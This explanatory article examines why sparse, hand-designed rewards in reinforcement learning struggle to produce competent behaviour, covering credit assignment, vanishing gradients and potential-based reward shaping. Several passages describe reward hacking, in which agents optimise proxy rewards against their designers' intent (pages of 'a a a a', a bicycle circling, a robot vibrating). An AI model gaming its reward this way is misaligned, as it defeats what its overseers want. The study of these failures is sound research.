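# Why sparse, hand-designed rewards struggle to produce human-like competence in reinforcement learning

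## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train systems that play board and video games, control robots and choose recommendations. The agent receives only a numerical score for what it has just done, whereas a supervised learner is given the right answer to each training example.

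This makes the method attractive where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot spell it out step by step. But the reward is a single number, which carries little information. A long-standing argument holds that it carries too little to produce, alone, an agent that uses language, is useful and is polite. An untrained agent will almost never earn a reward given only for such behaviour. Designers can write an easier reward by hand, but the agent then tends to learn whatever that reward measures, which may not be the behaviour they wanted.

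### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Suppose a colleague, Ana, writes to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday and where the slides are. An agent with access to the calendar and shared folders has to give her a useful and polite answer.

The agent types its reply one character at a time, and each character is an action. The environment is everything those actions affect: the mail program, the calendar and Ana. The state is the situation at a given moment. For most purposes that means Ana's message plus the reply so far, although strictly it also includes facts the agent cannot observe, such as Ana's mood. The online textbook *AI Safety 101* presents the process as a loop in which the agent acts, the state changes, and the environment returns an observation and a reward.

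A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An untrained policy might give every key the same probability in every state. Training then shifts probability towards actions that bring more reward.

The reward is a single number that follows each action. Say the agent receives 1 when it sends a reply that Ana finds both useful and polite, and 0 in every other case, including each keystroke along the way. The return adds up the rewards from a given step onwards and usually gives later ones less weight:

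G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and the reward of 1 follows the 200th action, the return counted from the first action is 0.99^199, or about 0.135.

A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a particular policy from there:

V^π(s) = E[G_t | S_t = s]

Reward and value can differ greatly. A half-typed reply that begins "Hi Ana, Friday at ten works" has received no reward yet, but its value is high if a competent policy will finish it and close to zero if random keystrokes will follow.

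### Sparse, delayed and misspecified rewards

A reward is sparse for a policy when it is the same, usually zero, for nearly everything the policy does, and dense when it often distinguishes the policy's better attempts from its worse ones. Ana's verdict is extremely sparse for the random typist, who could send her gibberish for years and receive only zeros. The same verdict is dense for a policy that satisfies her half the time, because almost any batch of replies will contain successes and failures to compare. A beginner's attempts nearly all fail, so a reward that is dense for a beginner has to distinguish some failures from others.

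*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a formal definition. A problem is ε-information sparse if

max_π E[ D_KL( P(Z | s, a) ‖ P(Z | s) ) ] ≤ ε

Here Z is the return, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. The definition means that knowing which action the agent took hardly changes the forecast of its return, whatever policy it follows. Because the definition takes the maximum over policies, it describes the problem as a whole. If the policy is instead fixed at the agent's current one, the same quantity measures how sparse the reward is for that agent.

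To use invented numbers, if a skilled policy satisfies Ana half the time and one careless phrase cuts that chance to one in ten, the divergence for that phrase is about 0.37 nats, or half a bit. If the random typist has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, which is generous, and one keystroke doubles it, the divergence is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so the rewards would provide almost no evidence that the keystroke was a good one.

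Researchers often confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones, according to the same survey. Actions may constantly affect a delayed reward, but the effect shows up late. If Ana graded every message out of ten, gibberish included, and sent her grades two weeks later, the rewards would be dense but badly delayed. The agent would have done many unrelated things in the meantime, and it might credit the wrong ones, since most learning methods rely on recency to decide which actions mattered. When a reward is sparse, the outcome barely varies, however promptly it arrives. This happens either because the environment is so random that actions hardly influence the outcome or, as with email, because only a few states or sequences of actions reach the goal.

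Misspecification is a separate fault, in which the reward favours something other than what its designer wants. For example, a reward of one point for every English word in the reply is dense from the outset, because random typing produces a stray "a" or "I" between spaces often enough to get a beginner started. But it would also give a high score to a page of "a a a a". Ana's verdict captures what the designer wants but gives a beginner nothing to work with. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward which exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse and hard to learn from, so practitioners tend to replace it.

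*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, which the agent should interpret in the context where the designer wrote it. Suppose a designer gives an agent one point for each word it writes. If the designer was picturing ordinary replies, the reward is reasonable evidence of what they want from those, but poor evidence about pages of "a a a a", which they never had in mind.

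A hand-designed reward comes from a rule that its designers wrote, such as one that gives an email reply points for a greeting, for the word "Friday" and for staying under a hundred words. A learned reward comes from a model that the designers fitted to human judgements or examples. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from users' feedback, then training a policy by reinforcement learning to do well on it. This separates what the agent should achieve from how it should achieve it. For email, people might compare pairs of replies, and the model would learn to predict which reply they prefer.

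Ana's verdict fits neither description, because she judges each reply herself. Her judgments are faithful but far too slow for an agent that needs millions of attempts. The origin of a reward also doesn't determine whether it is sparse. A programmer can write a rule that rewards only a perfect reply, and a learned model can give every string of gibberish the same low score.

### Finding a success and learning from it

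An agent with a sparse reward must solve two problems, exploration and credit assignment. Exploration means trying actions with unknown results to find any behaviour that is rewarded. Credit assignment means working out which actions in an attempt led to the reward.

The credit assignment survey illustrates the difference with a standard test environment in which an agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. An untrained agent first gets through by chance, through exploration. To make a repeat likely, it still has to connect the reward to the key, which it may have picked up long before, and ignore the wandering in between. If it does, it will reach the door more often, and the extra successes will improve its estimates further.

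In the email case, the agent would have to explore until it produced a first reply that Ana accepts. It would then have to use credit assignment to work out that "Friday at ten works" and the link to the slides mattered, while a remark about the weather did not.

The distinction helps diagnose why an agent fails to learn. If its experience contains no successes, better credit assignment cannot help. If it contains a reasonable number and the agent still fails to improve, the problem is credit assignment rather than exploration. How many successes are enough is an open question. The survey describes this threshold as the minimum share of successful attempts that a method needs before it starts to converge on the best policy. Several widely used algorithms struggle to learn reliably from a handful of successes and improve markedly when programmers make them revisit those successes more often,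 so a single chance success might not be enough.

### Christiano's email problem

The argument relies on only a modest sense of "human-like competence". The agent should write sentences that a reader understands in context, give the sender what they need, and use a tone that suits the relationship between the two people. For Ana, a useful reply gives the right day and a working link. A reply can meet some of these criteria and fail others. "Thank you so much for your message, I'll look into it!" is fluent and polite but doesn't help her, while "Friday. Slides are where they always are." answers both her questions but may well annoy her. The term describes only the agent's behaviour, not whether it learned as a person learns or has any inner life.

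Using an email as the test case follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His essay "Thoughts on reward engineering" is part of *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a sequence of essays about one approach to making AI systems do what people want. The sequence is dated 29 October 2018, and the essay had appeared by 29 January 2019, when Shah (2019) summarised it in *Alignment Newsletter #43*.

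Christiano imagines an overseer, who might be a user or a team of engineers, choosing a reward R(a) for a single action a. A whole email counts as one action. This simplification removes delay but not the rarity of good emails, since almost every possible string is nonsense and nearly all are equally bad. Sparse reward is the fifth of six difficulties in the essay, which also include long time horizons and inconsistent human judgement. Christiano calls all six relatively straightforward as problems of choosing a reward, but allows that the learning tasks themselves may be very hard.

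The usual response is to make the reward easier to earn, with what Christiano calls a "trail of breadcrumbs" leading towards good behaviour. One version of this is called reward shaping. According to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), it was inspired by animal training and adds supplementary rewards to make a problem easier to learn. Reward engineering is a broader term that also covers designing a reward function from scratch or using another algorithm to design it.

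Christiano accepts the breadcrumbs but objects, at least conceptually, to treating them as a change in the reward. The problem should stay as the overseer posed it. The extra rewards are then a "hint" about how to solve it, which the agent follows closely at first and less and less as training goes on. The essay gives no formula, but a simple schedule would look like this:

R_k(a) = λ_k H(a) + (1 − λ_k) R(a)

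R is the true reward, H is the hint, and λ_k falls from 1 to 0 as the training step k increases. For the email, H might give points for English words, a greeting and a mention of Friday. By the end of training, only Ana's verdict counts. Shah stresses that training has to finish on the true reward rather than the shaped one. Shaping rewards that come from potential functions are an exception, because they leave the best policy unchanged even if they stay in place.

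The delicate part of such a schedule is the handover from the hint to the real reward. By the time the hint fades, the policy must already satisfy Ana now and then, or the real reward will be as sparse for it as it was for the random typist. A hint can therefore describe a good email inaccurately, as long as it brings the agent to a point where the real reward is no longer sparse.

Besides points for good words, Christiano's examples of hints include artificially heavy discounting, which makes the agent attend to the near future, and partial credit for behaviour that looks promising. Demonstrations are also hints, so a folder of good replies written by people counts even though it is not a reward.

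### The argument in five steps

The case against relying on sparse, hand-designed rewards can now be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Acceptable behaviour is rare among possible behaviours.** Of all the strings that an agent could send to Ana, almost none would answer her questions, let alone politely.
2. **A learner that never meets a difference in reward learns nothing from it.** If every attempt scores zero, the scores give no reason to prefer one action to another.
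3. **Making the reward denser by hand requires intermediate measures.** Designers have to find something they can compute, such as spelling or the presence of a greeting, that separates some failed replies from others.
4. **Those measures come apart from the goal when an agent optimises them.** The agent finds ways to score well that defeat the designers' purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.
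5. **So human-like competence needs another source of information**, beyond a sparse reward and the additions that designers write by hand.

Christiano argues for only part of the chain. His essay is the source for the rarity of good emails and the trail of partial rewards, and he is hopeful about hints. He also expects that powerful learners will need reward functions that people train instead of writing directly. That is close to the conclusion, but he bases it on a different reason, the complexity of human preferences.

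The first premise is about the number of possible strings, and the second is about the attempts a learner actually makes, so together they pose a problem only for a learner whose attempts roughly resemble a random sample of strings. The third premise covers only rewards written by hand. A reward model trained on people's preferences falls outside it and would count as one of the other sources in the conclusion, as would demonstrations or a large body of human text.

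The fourth premise could mean that hand-written measures tend to fail, or that they must fail under enough optimisation. If they only tend to fail, a careful designer might still find a set that works long enough for the real reward to take over, and the conclusion is then about how much difficulty and effort this involves. If they must fail, the conclusion is much stronger, but the argument must also explain why designers could not remove the measures before they fail.

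## Why a rare reward gives a learner little to follow

### Counting the possible replies

The argument's first premise, that acceptable behaviour is rare among possible behaviours, comes down to arithmetic. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the agent has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sends Ana a reply of exactly 20. The number of replies it could write is

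50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or roughly 10⁹⁴. Nobody knows how many of them Ana would accept, but 10³⁰ is a generous guess. It is about the number she would accept if 32 different tokens were fine at every position, whatever came before. An agent that picks each token uniformly at random then succeeds with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁴. If it had sent a million replies a second since the Big Bang, its chance of having satisfied her even once would be around 4 × 10⁻⁴¹. The exact guess hardly matters. With a trillion times as many acceptable replies, the probability per attempt is still only 10⁻⁵².

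This count assumes that the agent has no prior knowledge. Picking uniformly means that "Friday" is no more likely after "see you on" than any of the other 49,999 tokens. For any other policy, the chance of success is the total probability it gives to acceptable replies:

p = Σ_{y ∈ G} π(y | x)

Here x is Ana's message and G is the set of replies she would accept. Prior knowledge changes the policy π but does not enlarge G. If an agent gives each token of a particular 20-token good reply a probability of one half, it will write that reply about once in a million attempts, since 2⁻²⁰ is about 10⁻⁶. Every other reply in G adds to its chance of success. A model already trained on human text can start with a much higher chance.

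The count also assumes that Ana judges only finished replies. If she told the agent after each token whether the reply was right so far, it could try every token at every position in at most 50,000 × 20, or one million, guesses. The original count is astronomical because the agent has to get all 20 tokens right together before it gets any reward.

### What one attempt can contribute

The second premise is that a learner that never meets a difference in reward learns nothing from it. Policy gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, make this easy to check. They adjust the policy's parameters θ in small steps, in the direction that most increases the expected reward:

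J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y)

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of this sum is

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

The term ∇log π_θ(y) is the change in parameters that makes reply y more likely. If R is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, the failures drop out of the sum, and what remains is

∇J(θ) = p × E[∇log π_θ(y) | y succeeds]

The gradient is the average of ∇log π over successful replies, multiplied by the probability of success, p. The average cannot grow large enough to make up for a tiny p. If the agent keeps a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, the average has a length of at most √40, or about 6.3, for a 20-token reply, so the random agent's gradient is shorter than 10⁻⁶³.

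The agent can't add up 10⁹⁴ terms, so it writes a batch of replies and averages R ∇log π over those. If every reply scores 0, the estimate is exactly zero and the parameters don't change. If every reply scores 5, the estimate is usually not zero, but it averages out to zero over many batches, so the updates are pure noise. Many methods subtract the batch's average reward first, which makes this estimate exactly zero too. The second premise is therefore true for policy gradients.

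The random agent's policy doesn't change until an attempt succeeds, so each attempt has the same probability p of success. The expected number of attempts to the first success, W, includes the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, a fresh start after failure. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. At p = 0.01, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 attempts all fail. For the random agent, the average is 10⁶⁴ attempts.

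Information theory puts a ceiling on what each verdict can teach. A 0-or-1 reward carries on average no more than its binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The last column below gives the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of success, p | Average wait for a success | Most bits per attempt | Chance that eight attempts differ |
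|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 |
| 10⁻⁶⁴ | 10⁶⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶² | 8 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |

Unlike reinforcement learning, supervised learning provides the most information when the model is least likely to be right. The essay *bits per sample* illustrates this with a model that has to complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability p of one in 100,000. A supervised trainer shows the model the right word, which provides −log₂ p, or about 16.6, bits of information. A reinforcement learner guesses "halcyon", learns only that this was wrong, and keeps guessing for roughly as many tries as there are words in its vocabulary.

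Counting bits can mislead, though, because some are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, whereas a reward is directly about the task. Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a strong language model in as few as ten training steps, which would seem impossible if all bits were equally useful. But the essay accepts that a reward supplies too few bits to teach language from scratch.

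How rarely a learner succeeds matters more than whether the reward arrives only once per attempt. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), a small network learned to reach a randomly placed goal even though its only reward was a 0 or 1 after 30 steps. It received a 1 if it spent the last three steps at the goal or right next to it, and each update used only 30 attempts. Random wandering presumably ended near the goal often enough to give the network some successes to compare with its failures.

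Engineers now deliberately control the contrast between successful and failed attempts. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to fix software bugs, with eight attempts at each task. They discarded any group of eight that all passed or all failed. If only one or two attempts passed, the model tried again from partway through a successful attempt. If six or seven passed, it tried again from partway through a failed one. Both changes push the success rate towards one half. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the number of groups with mixed results rose from 25.9 to 36.7 per batch, and training matched the ordinary method's best score in about half the time. The method still needs at least one success, because eight failures leave no successful attempt to resume.

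### Combination locks and mountain car

Researchers study the same difficulty in a toy problem, the combination lock. Imagine a row of H positions with two buttons at each. One button moves the agent forward, the other sends it back to the start, and only the end of the row pays a reward. Let E_h be the average number of random presses needed to reach position h. To get one position further, the agent has to reach h, press once more, and half the time begin again, so E_{h+1} = 2E_h + 2. Starting from E_0 = 0, this gives

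E_H = 2^{H+1} − 2

A lock with 10 positions takes 2,046 presses on average, one with 20 takes about 2.1 million, and one with 50 takes about 2 × 10¹⁵.

The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version of the lock in which a wrong action ends the attempt. It notes that an algorithm that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess all H actions at once. A common way to explore is to take an occasional random action. This works tolerably in problems with a single decision, but here its losses grow exponentially with the length of the lock.

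Better estimates of the gradient don't solve this. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a similar chain with four actions per state and assumes the learner can compute its gradient exactly. If the useful action has a probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^{H/4} once the chain is long enough for the theorem to apply. At H = 1,000 that is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, so a learner that stops when its gradient is nearly zero would stop immediately, even though its policy's value is at least 125 below the best possible. Spreading the starting states across the environment, so that some attempts begin close to the reward, helps in many cases but not all. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem, with at most three actions per state, in which ordinary policy gradient is exponentially slow even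 with a uniform spread of starting states.

Mountain car, a standard test problem, shows that a reward can arrive at every step and still give a learner little to follow. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent receives −1 at every step until it arrives. If each attempt stops after 200 steps and there is no discounting, every failure returns exactly −200, whether the car nearly reached the top or never left the bottom. The penalty favours faster routes once the agent has found one, but until the first success it gives no information about where the goal is.

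Even so, a penalty like this can help some learners explore. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) studied algorithms that keep a separate estimate of the return for each action in each state. If all the estimates start at 0 and each action carries a one-point penalty, tried actions soon look worse than untried ones, so an agent that always picks the highest estimate keeps trying new actions. Earlier researchers had concluded that uninformed learners could need exponential time to reach a goal. Koenig and Simmons proved that a penalty per action, or suitable starting estimates, is enough to make the task tractable. A policy gradient learner that only compares the returns of whole failed attempts gets no such benefit from the penalty.

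### What directed exploration needs

Directed exploration means keeping track of what the agent has tried and seeking out what it hasn't. On the two-button lock, the agent presses a button, and if that sends it back to the start, it repeats the presses it knows to be right and then tries the other button. In the worst case it guesses wrong once at every position, which for 20 positions takes 230 presses instead of 2.1 million. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* states explicitly that its result does not rule out such methods. Algorithms that explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve its chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

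The trick relies on feedback other than the reward, since the agent can see that it is back at the start and can recognise a position it has visited before. In an ordinary lock, a visible wrong turn rules out many candidate policies at once. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this feedback by building a variant that disguises the good and bad states. On a first visit, the learner can't tell that it has gone wrong until the end, where the only difference is a 50% chance of a reward of 1 instead of a 75% chance.

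Experiments with locks show similar limits. Many practical systems approximate directed exploration with a novelty bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar states. This bonus has also helped on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), where irrelevant detail obscured the state of the lock, a standard policy gradient method with a novelty bonus solved locks of length 5 and 10, while a method that learned to recover the underlying state solved every length tested. *PC-PG* (2020) used a harder problem with two locks and a small penalty for each correct step, and a method with a novelty bonus succeeded only about half the time.

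After writing 19 tokens of Ana's email, the agent could be in any of about 2 × 10⁸⁹ states, one for each string it might have written. With that many states, even an algorithm whose number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states is impractical. The keyboard also doesn't reset when a sentence turns into nonsense. To explore efficiently, the agent would have to know that "Friday at ten works" and "Ten on Friday is fine" are nearly the same state while "Friday ten the of" is a dead end, but that is much of what it was supposed to learn.

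Someone could also supply easier versions of the task. *TorsionNet* (2020) calculates that random exploration needs on the order of 2^T samples for a lock of length T, but only about T³ if the agent first masters locks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. This works because whoever sets the sequence already knows how to divide the task into steps.

### When the reward barely varies

Graded rewards can be sparse too, if the policy's outputs nearly all score about the same. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of the gradient result above. For a prompt x, with rewards between −1 and 1,

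‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L C(x) σ(x)^{2/3}

V(x) is the model's expected reward on the prompt, L is the length of the output, C(x) measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. The gradient is small when σ(x) is small, even if the average reward is far below what the model could achieve. For a 0-or-1 reward, the bound is looser than the direct calculation because it shrinks like p^{1/3} instead of p, but it also covers graded rewards.

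Supervised learning avoids this problem because it follows ∇log π for a correct answer without multiplying by p. In a simplified setting with linear models, Razin and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning needs time of order at least 1/σ² to make the correct answer the most likely one, while supervised learning needs only order ln(1/σ). If σ² is one in a million, then, ignoring constants, reinforcement learning needs at least a million units of time and supervised learning needs about seven.

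To see how often this happens in practice, they fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often just continued the passage, so its likely outputs all scored about equally badly. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards least on prompts like these. The change correlated at 0.48 with the initial spread of rewards, compared with 0.05 under supervised training.

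That correlation could reflect bad luck in sampling, so the researchers also built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its guesses over several labels per example, then gave a reward of +1 for one label and −1 for the rest. Reinforcement learning did well when the rewarded label was among the model's existing guesses, but otherwise failed to reach a high reward in any reasonable time. Supervised training learned quickly in both cases. A learner can therefore get stuck even when its gradient accounts for the reward of every label.

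On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, and raising the learning rate or making the outputs more random didn't help. With a supervised phase first, it reached 0.537. Labels for 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual supervised steps were enough to get 96% of the reward reached after the full phase. These models are tiny by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback, so the figures may not carry over to modern systems.

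In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to learned rewards. Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, which is how often they rank two outputs correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. If one grader gives Ana's best and worst replies 9 and 2, and another gives them 5.01 and 5.00, their rankings agree, but the second grader's scores hardly vary.

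The experiment used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a high-quality reward model whose scores served as the true reward, standing in for people's preferences. The researchers trained five less accurate reward models on its rankings. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. This model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the true reward. The reward model with the highest variance, 0.630, correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs.

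The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an inaccurate reward model could even raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Those figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately extreme, so the exact values mean little. But with longer training on an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. That fits Christiano's advice to use hints early and finish on the real reward.

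### Necessary steps that earn nothing

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, argue that how often rewards occur is, on its own, a poor guide to a task's difficulty. They define reward density as the share of possible transitions that give more than the usual reward. In a small grid world, 3 of 101 transitions led to the goal and were rewarded. Removing up to four unrewarded moves raised the density slightly, to at most 3 in 97, but a randomly moving agent then reached the goal less often. This is a counterexample to the rule that denser rewards make a task easier, but the change in density is too small to show how much density usually matters.

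They consider where the rewards fall more important. Many tasks have a bottleneck, a set of transitions that every route from start to goal has to cross. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if crossing it earns no reward. For instance, the agent has to open the shared folder to send Ana a working link, but Ana judges the finished email and gives no separate reward for that step.

Molinghen and Lenaerts's main test was a cooperative game in which four agents have to get past three lasers. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, a death subtracts 1 and ends the attempt, and getting past a laser earns nothing. They trained five algorithms for 4 million steps, with 16 random seeds each. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to look for useful subgoals,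 yet they did no better than a simpler method already known to fail on this map. When the researchers added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, all five algorithms learned to complete the map.

None of the five gives a bonus for visiting new states, so the result doesn't show that directed exploration would fail. A beginner may also find the lasers punishing rather than just unrewarding, since an agent that runs into one by accident usually loses a point.

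On a smaller map with two lasers, the researchers delayed the crossing reward by zero to four steps and ran each version with 30 seeds. Reward density was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies the shorter the delay.

An agent that could find the bottlenecks itself would not need anyone to mark them. Molinghen and Lenaerts tried an existing method that maps the states an agent has visited and looks for narrow links between them. On a very simple map, it found the bottleneck with one agent, gave a less certain result with two, and missed it with three. Other methods compare successful attempts with failed ones, so they can't begin until an attempt has succeeded. The crossing rewards worked because the researchers already knew that getting past the lasers was necessary.

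## Reward shaping and the rule that keeps the goal unchanged

The crossing rewards that helped the agents in the laser game are a form of reward shaping. The argument's fourth premise is that agents will exploit such additions to the reward. But one family of additions cannot change which policy is best.

### From animal training to a theorem

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 trained complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simpler actions. In 1975 Evan Porteus published a mathematical version that transforms a decision problem without changing its solution. In the 1990s roboticists shaped rewards with hand-picked numbers, as Maja Matarić did for groups of learning robots. This often sped up learning, but it also produced a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a soccer robot that vibrated next to the ball.

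Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number. For each move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives its original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a map. Apart from the effect of discounting, the agent gains reward for climbing and loses the same amount on the way back down. Whatever potential function the designer picks, the same policies are optimal with or without the extra reward.

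Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: no other addition is safe in every environment, except one that simply rescales the whole reward. Roughly, any other bonus gives different totals for two routes from the same state to the same ending. If the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better under the original reward, the agent will prefer the wrong one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this result applies when the designer assumes nothing about the environment's dynamics or rewards. A designer who knows the task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

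### Why the bonuses cancel

The proof that potentials are safe takes only a few lines. Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^{T−1}[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

to its return. The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term in the middle. Only the two ends survive:

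γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an attempt can end, the first of these terms vanishes. It also vanishes if the attempt never ends, provided Φ is bounded, because γ^T shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt began. For every policy π,

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

where V′ is the value with shaping. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. As Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out, this protects nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

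For example, an agent starts at state 2 on a line of states numbered 0 to 5. It moves one step left or right at a time and receives a reward of 1 on reaching 5, where the attempt ends. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to 5 gives a discounted return of 0.9² = 0.81, and pacing between 2 and 3 forever gives 0.

If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step to the right, finishing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. Pacing between 2 and 3 forever earns the bonus on every other step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the agent does better by never finishing.

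With the potential Φ(s) = s for states 0 to 4 and Φ(5) = 0, a step from 2 to 3 gives a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and the step back gives 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. Finishing from state 2 gives rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and, on the last step, 1 − 4 = −3. The discounted total is −1.19, compared with −2 for pacing between 2 and 3 forever.

| Added reward | Finishing | Pacing between 2 and 3 | Advantage of finishing |
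|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 for each step right | 3.52 | 5.26 | −1.74 |
| Φ(s) = s, with Φ(5) = 0 | −1.19 | −2.00 | 0.81 |
| Φ(s) = s − 5 | 3.81 | 3.00 | 0.81 |

The last row uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Each round trip between 2 and 3 now earns a positive bonus of 0.57, but finishing is still better by 0.81. Potential-based shaping can therefore reward going round in a loop, contrary to what people sometimes say, but never enough to make looping the better choice.

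Ng and colleagues' converse still allows a bonus that is not potential-based to be harmless in a particular task. A bonus of 0.2 for each step right along the line is one example, because finishing remains the best policy as long as the bonus stays below about 0.27. To calculate that limit, a designer needs to know the layout of the line and the size of the final reward.

### What stays the same for the learner

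If shaping subtracts the same constant from the return of every policy, it also leaves the gradient of the expected return unchanged. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, mention this as a reassuring property, but it also means that the exact gradient for the random typist writing to Ana is still shorter than 10⁻⁶³, whichever potential the designer adds. Shaping doesn't help a learner that compares the total scores of eight finished emails either, because if Ana rejects all eight, they all have the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀).

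Shaping can only help a learner that learns from part of an attempt. Many learners do this by estimating the value of each state and updating their policy from the rewards of a few steps plus the estimate for the state they have reached. Early in training those estimates are poor, and a rise in potential is a better guide. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that shaping provides no help if the learner's value estimates already account for Φ exactly, because each update is then the same as it would be without shaping.

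Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain that the original theorem covered problems that go on forever or end in a single absorbing state. In 2017 Marek Grześ extended it to attempts that can end in many different states, by setting the potential to zero at the last step. Otherwise the term γ^T Φ(s_T) stays in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Suppose a designer uses the number of English words in Ana's draft as the potential. If the finished email keeps its potential, the agent gets a high return for a page of "a a a a". If the potential drops to zero when the agent sends the email, the agent loses everything it gained from the count.

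Taking the points back means that sending a wordy email brings a large loss unless Ana likes it, so a beginner at first associates sending with losses. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive limits on the size of the potential for this reason. In the simplest case, the potential has to stay below the reward for success so that reaching the goal still brings a gain.

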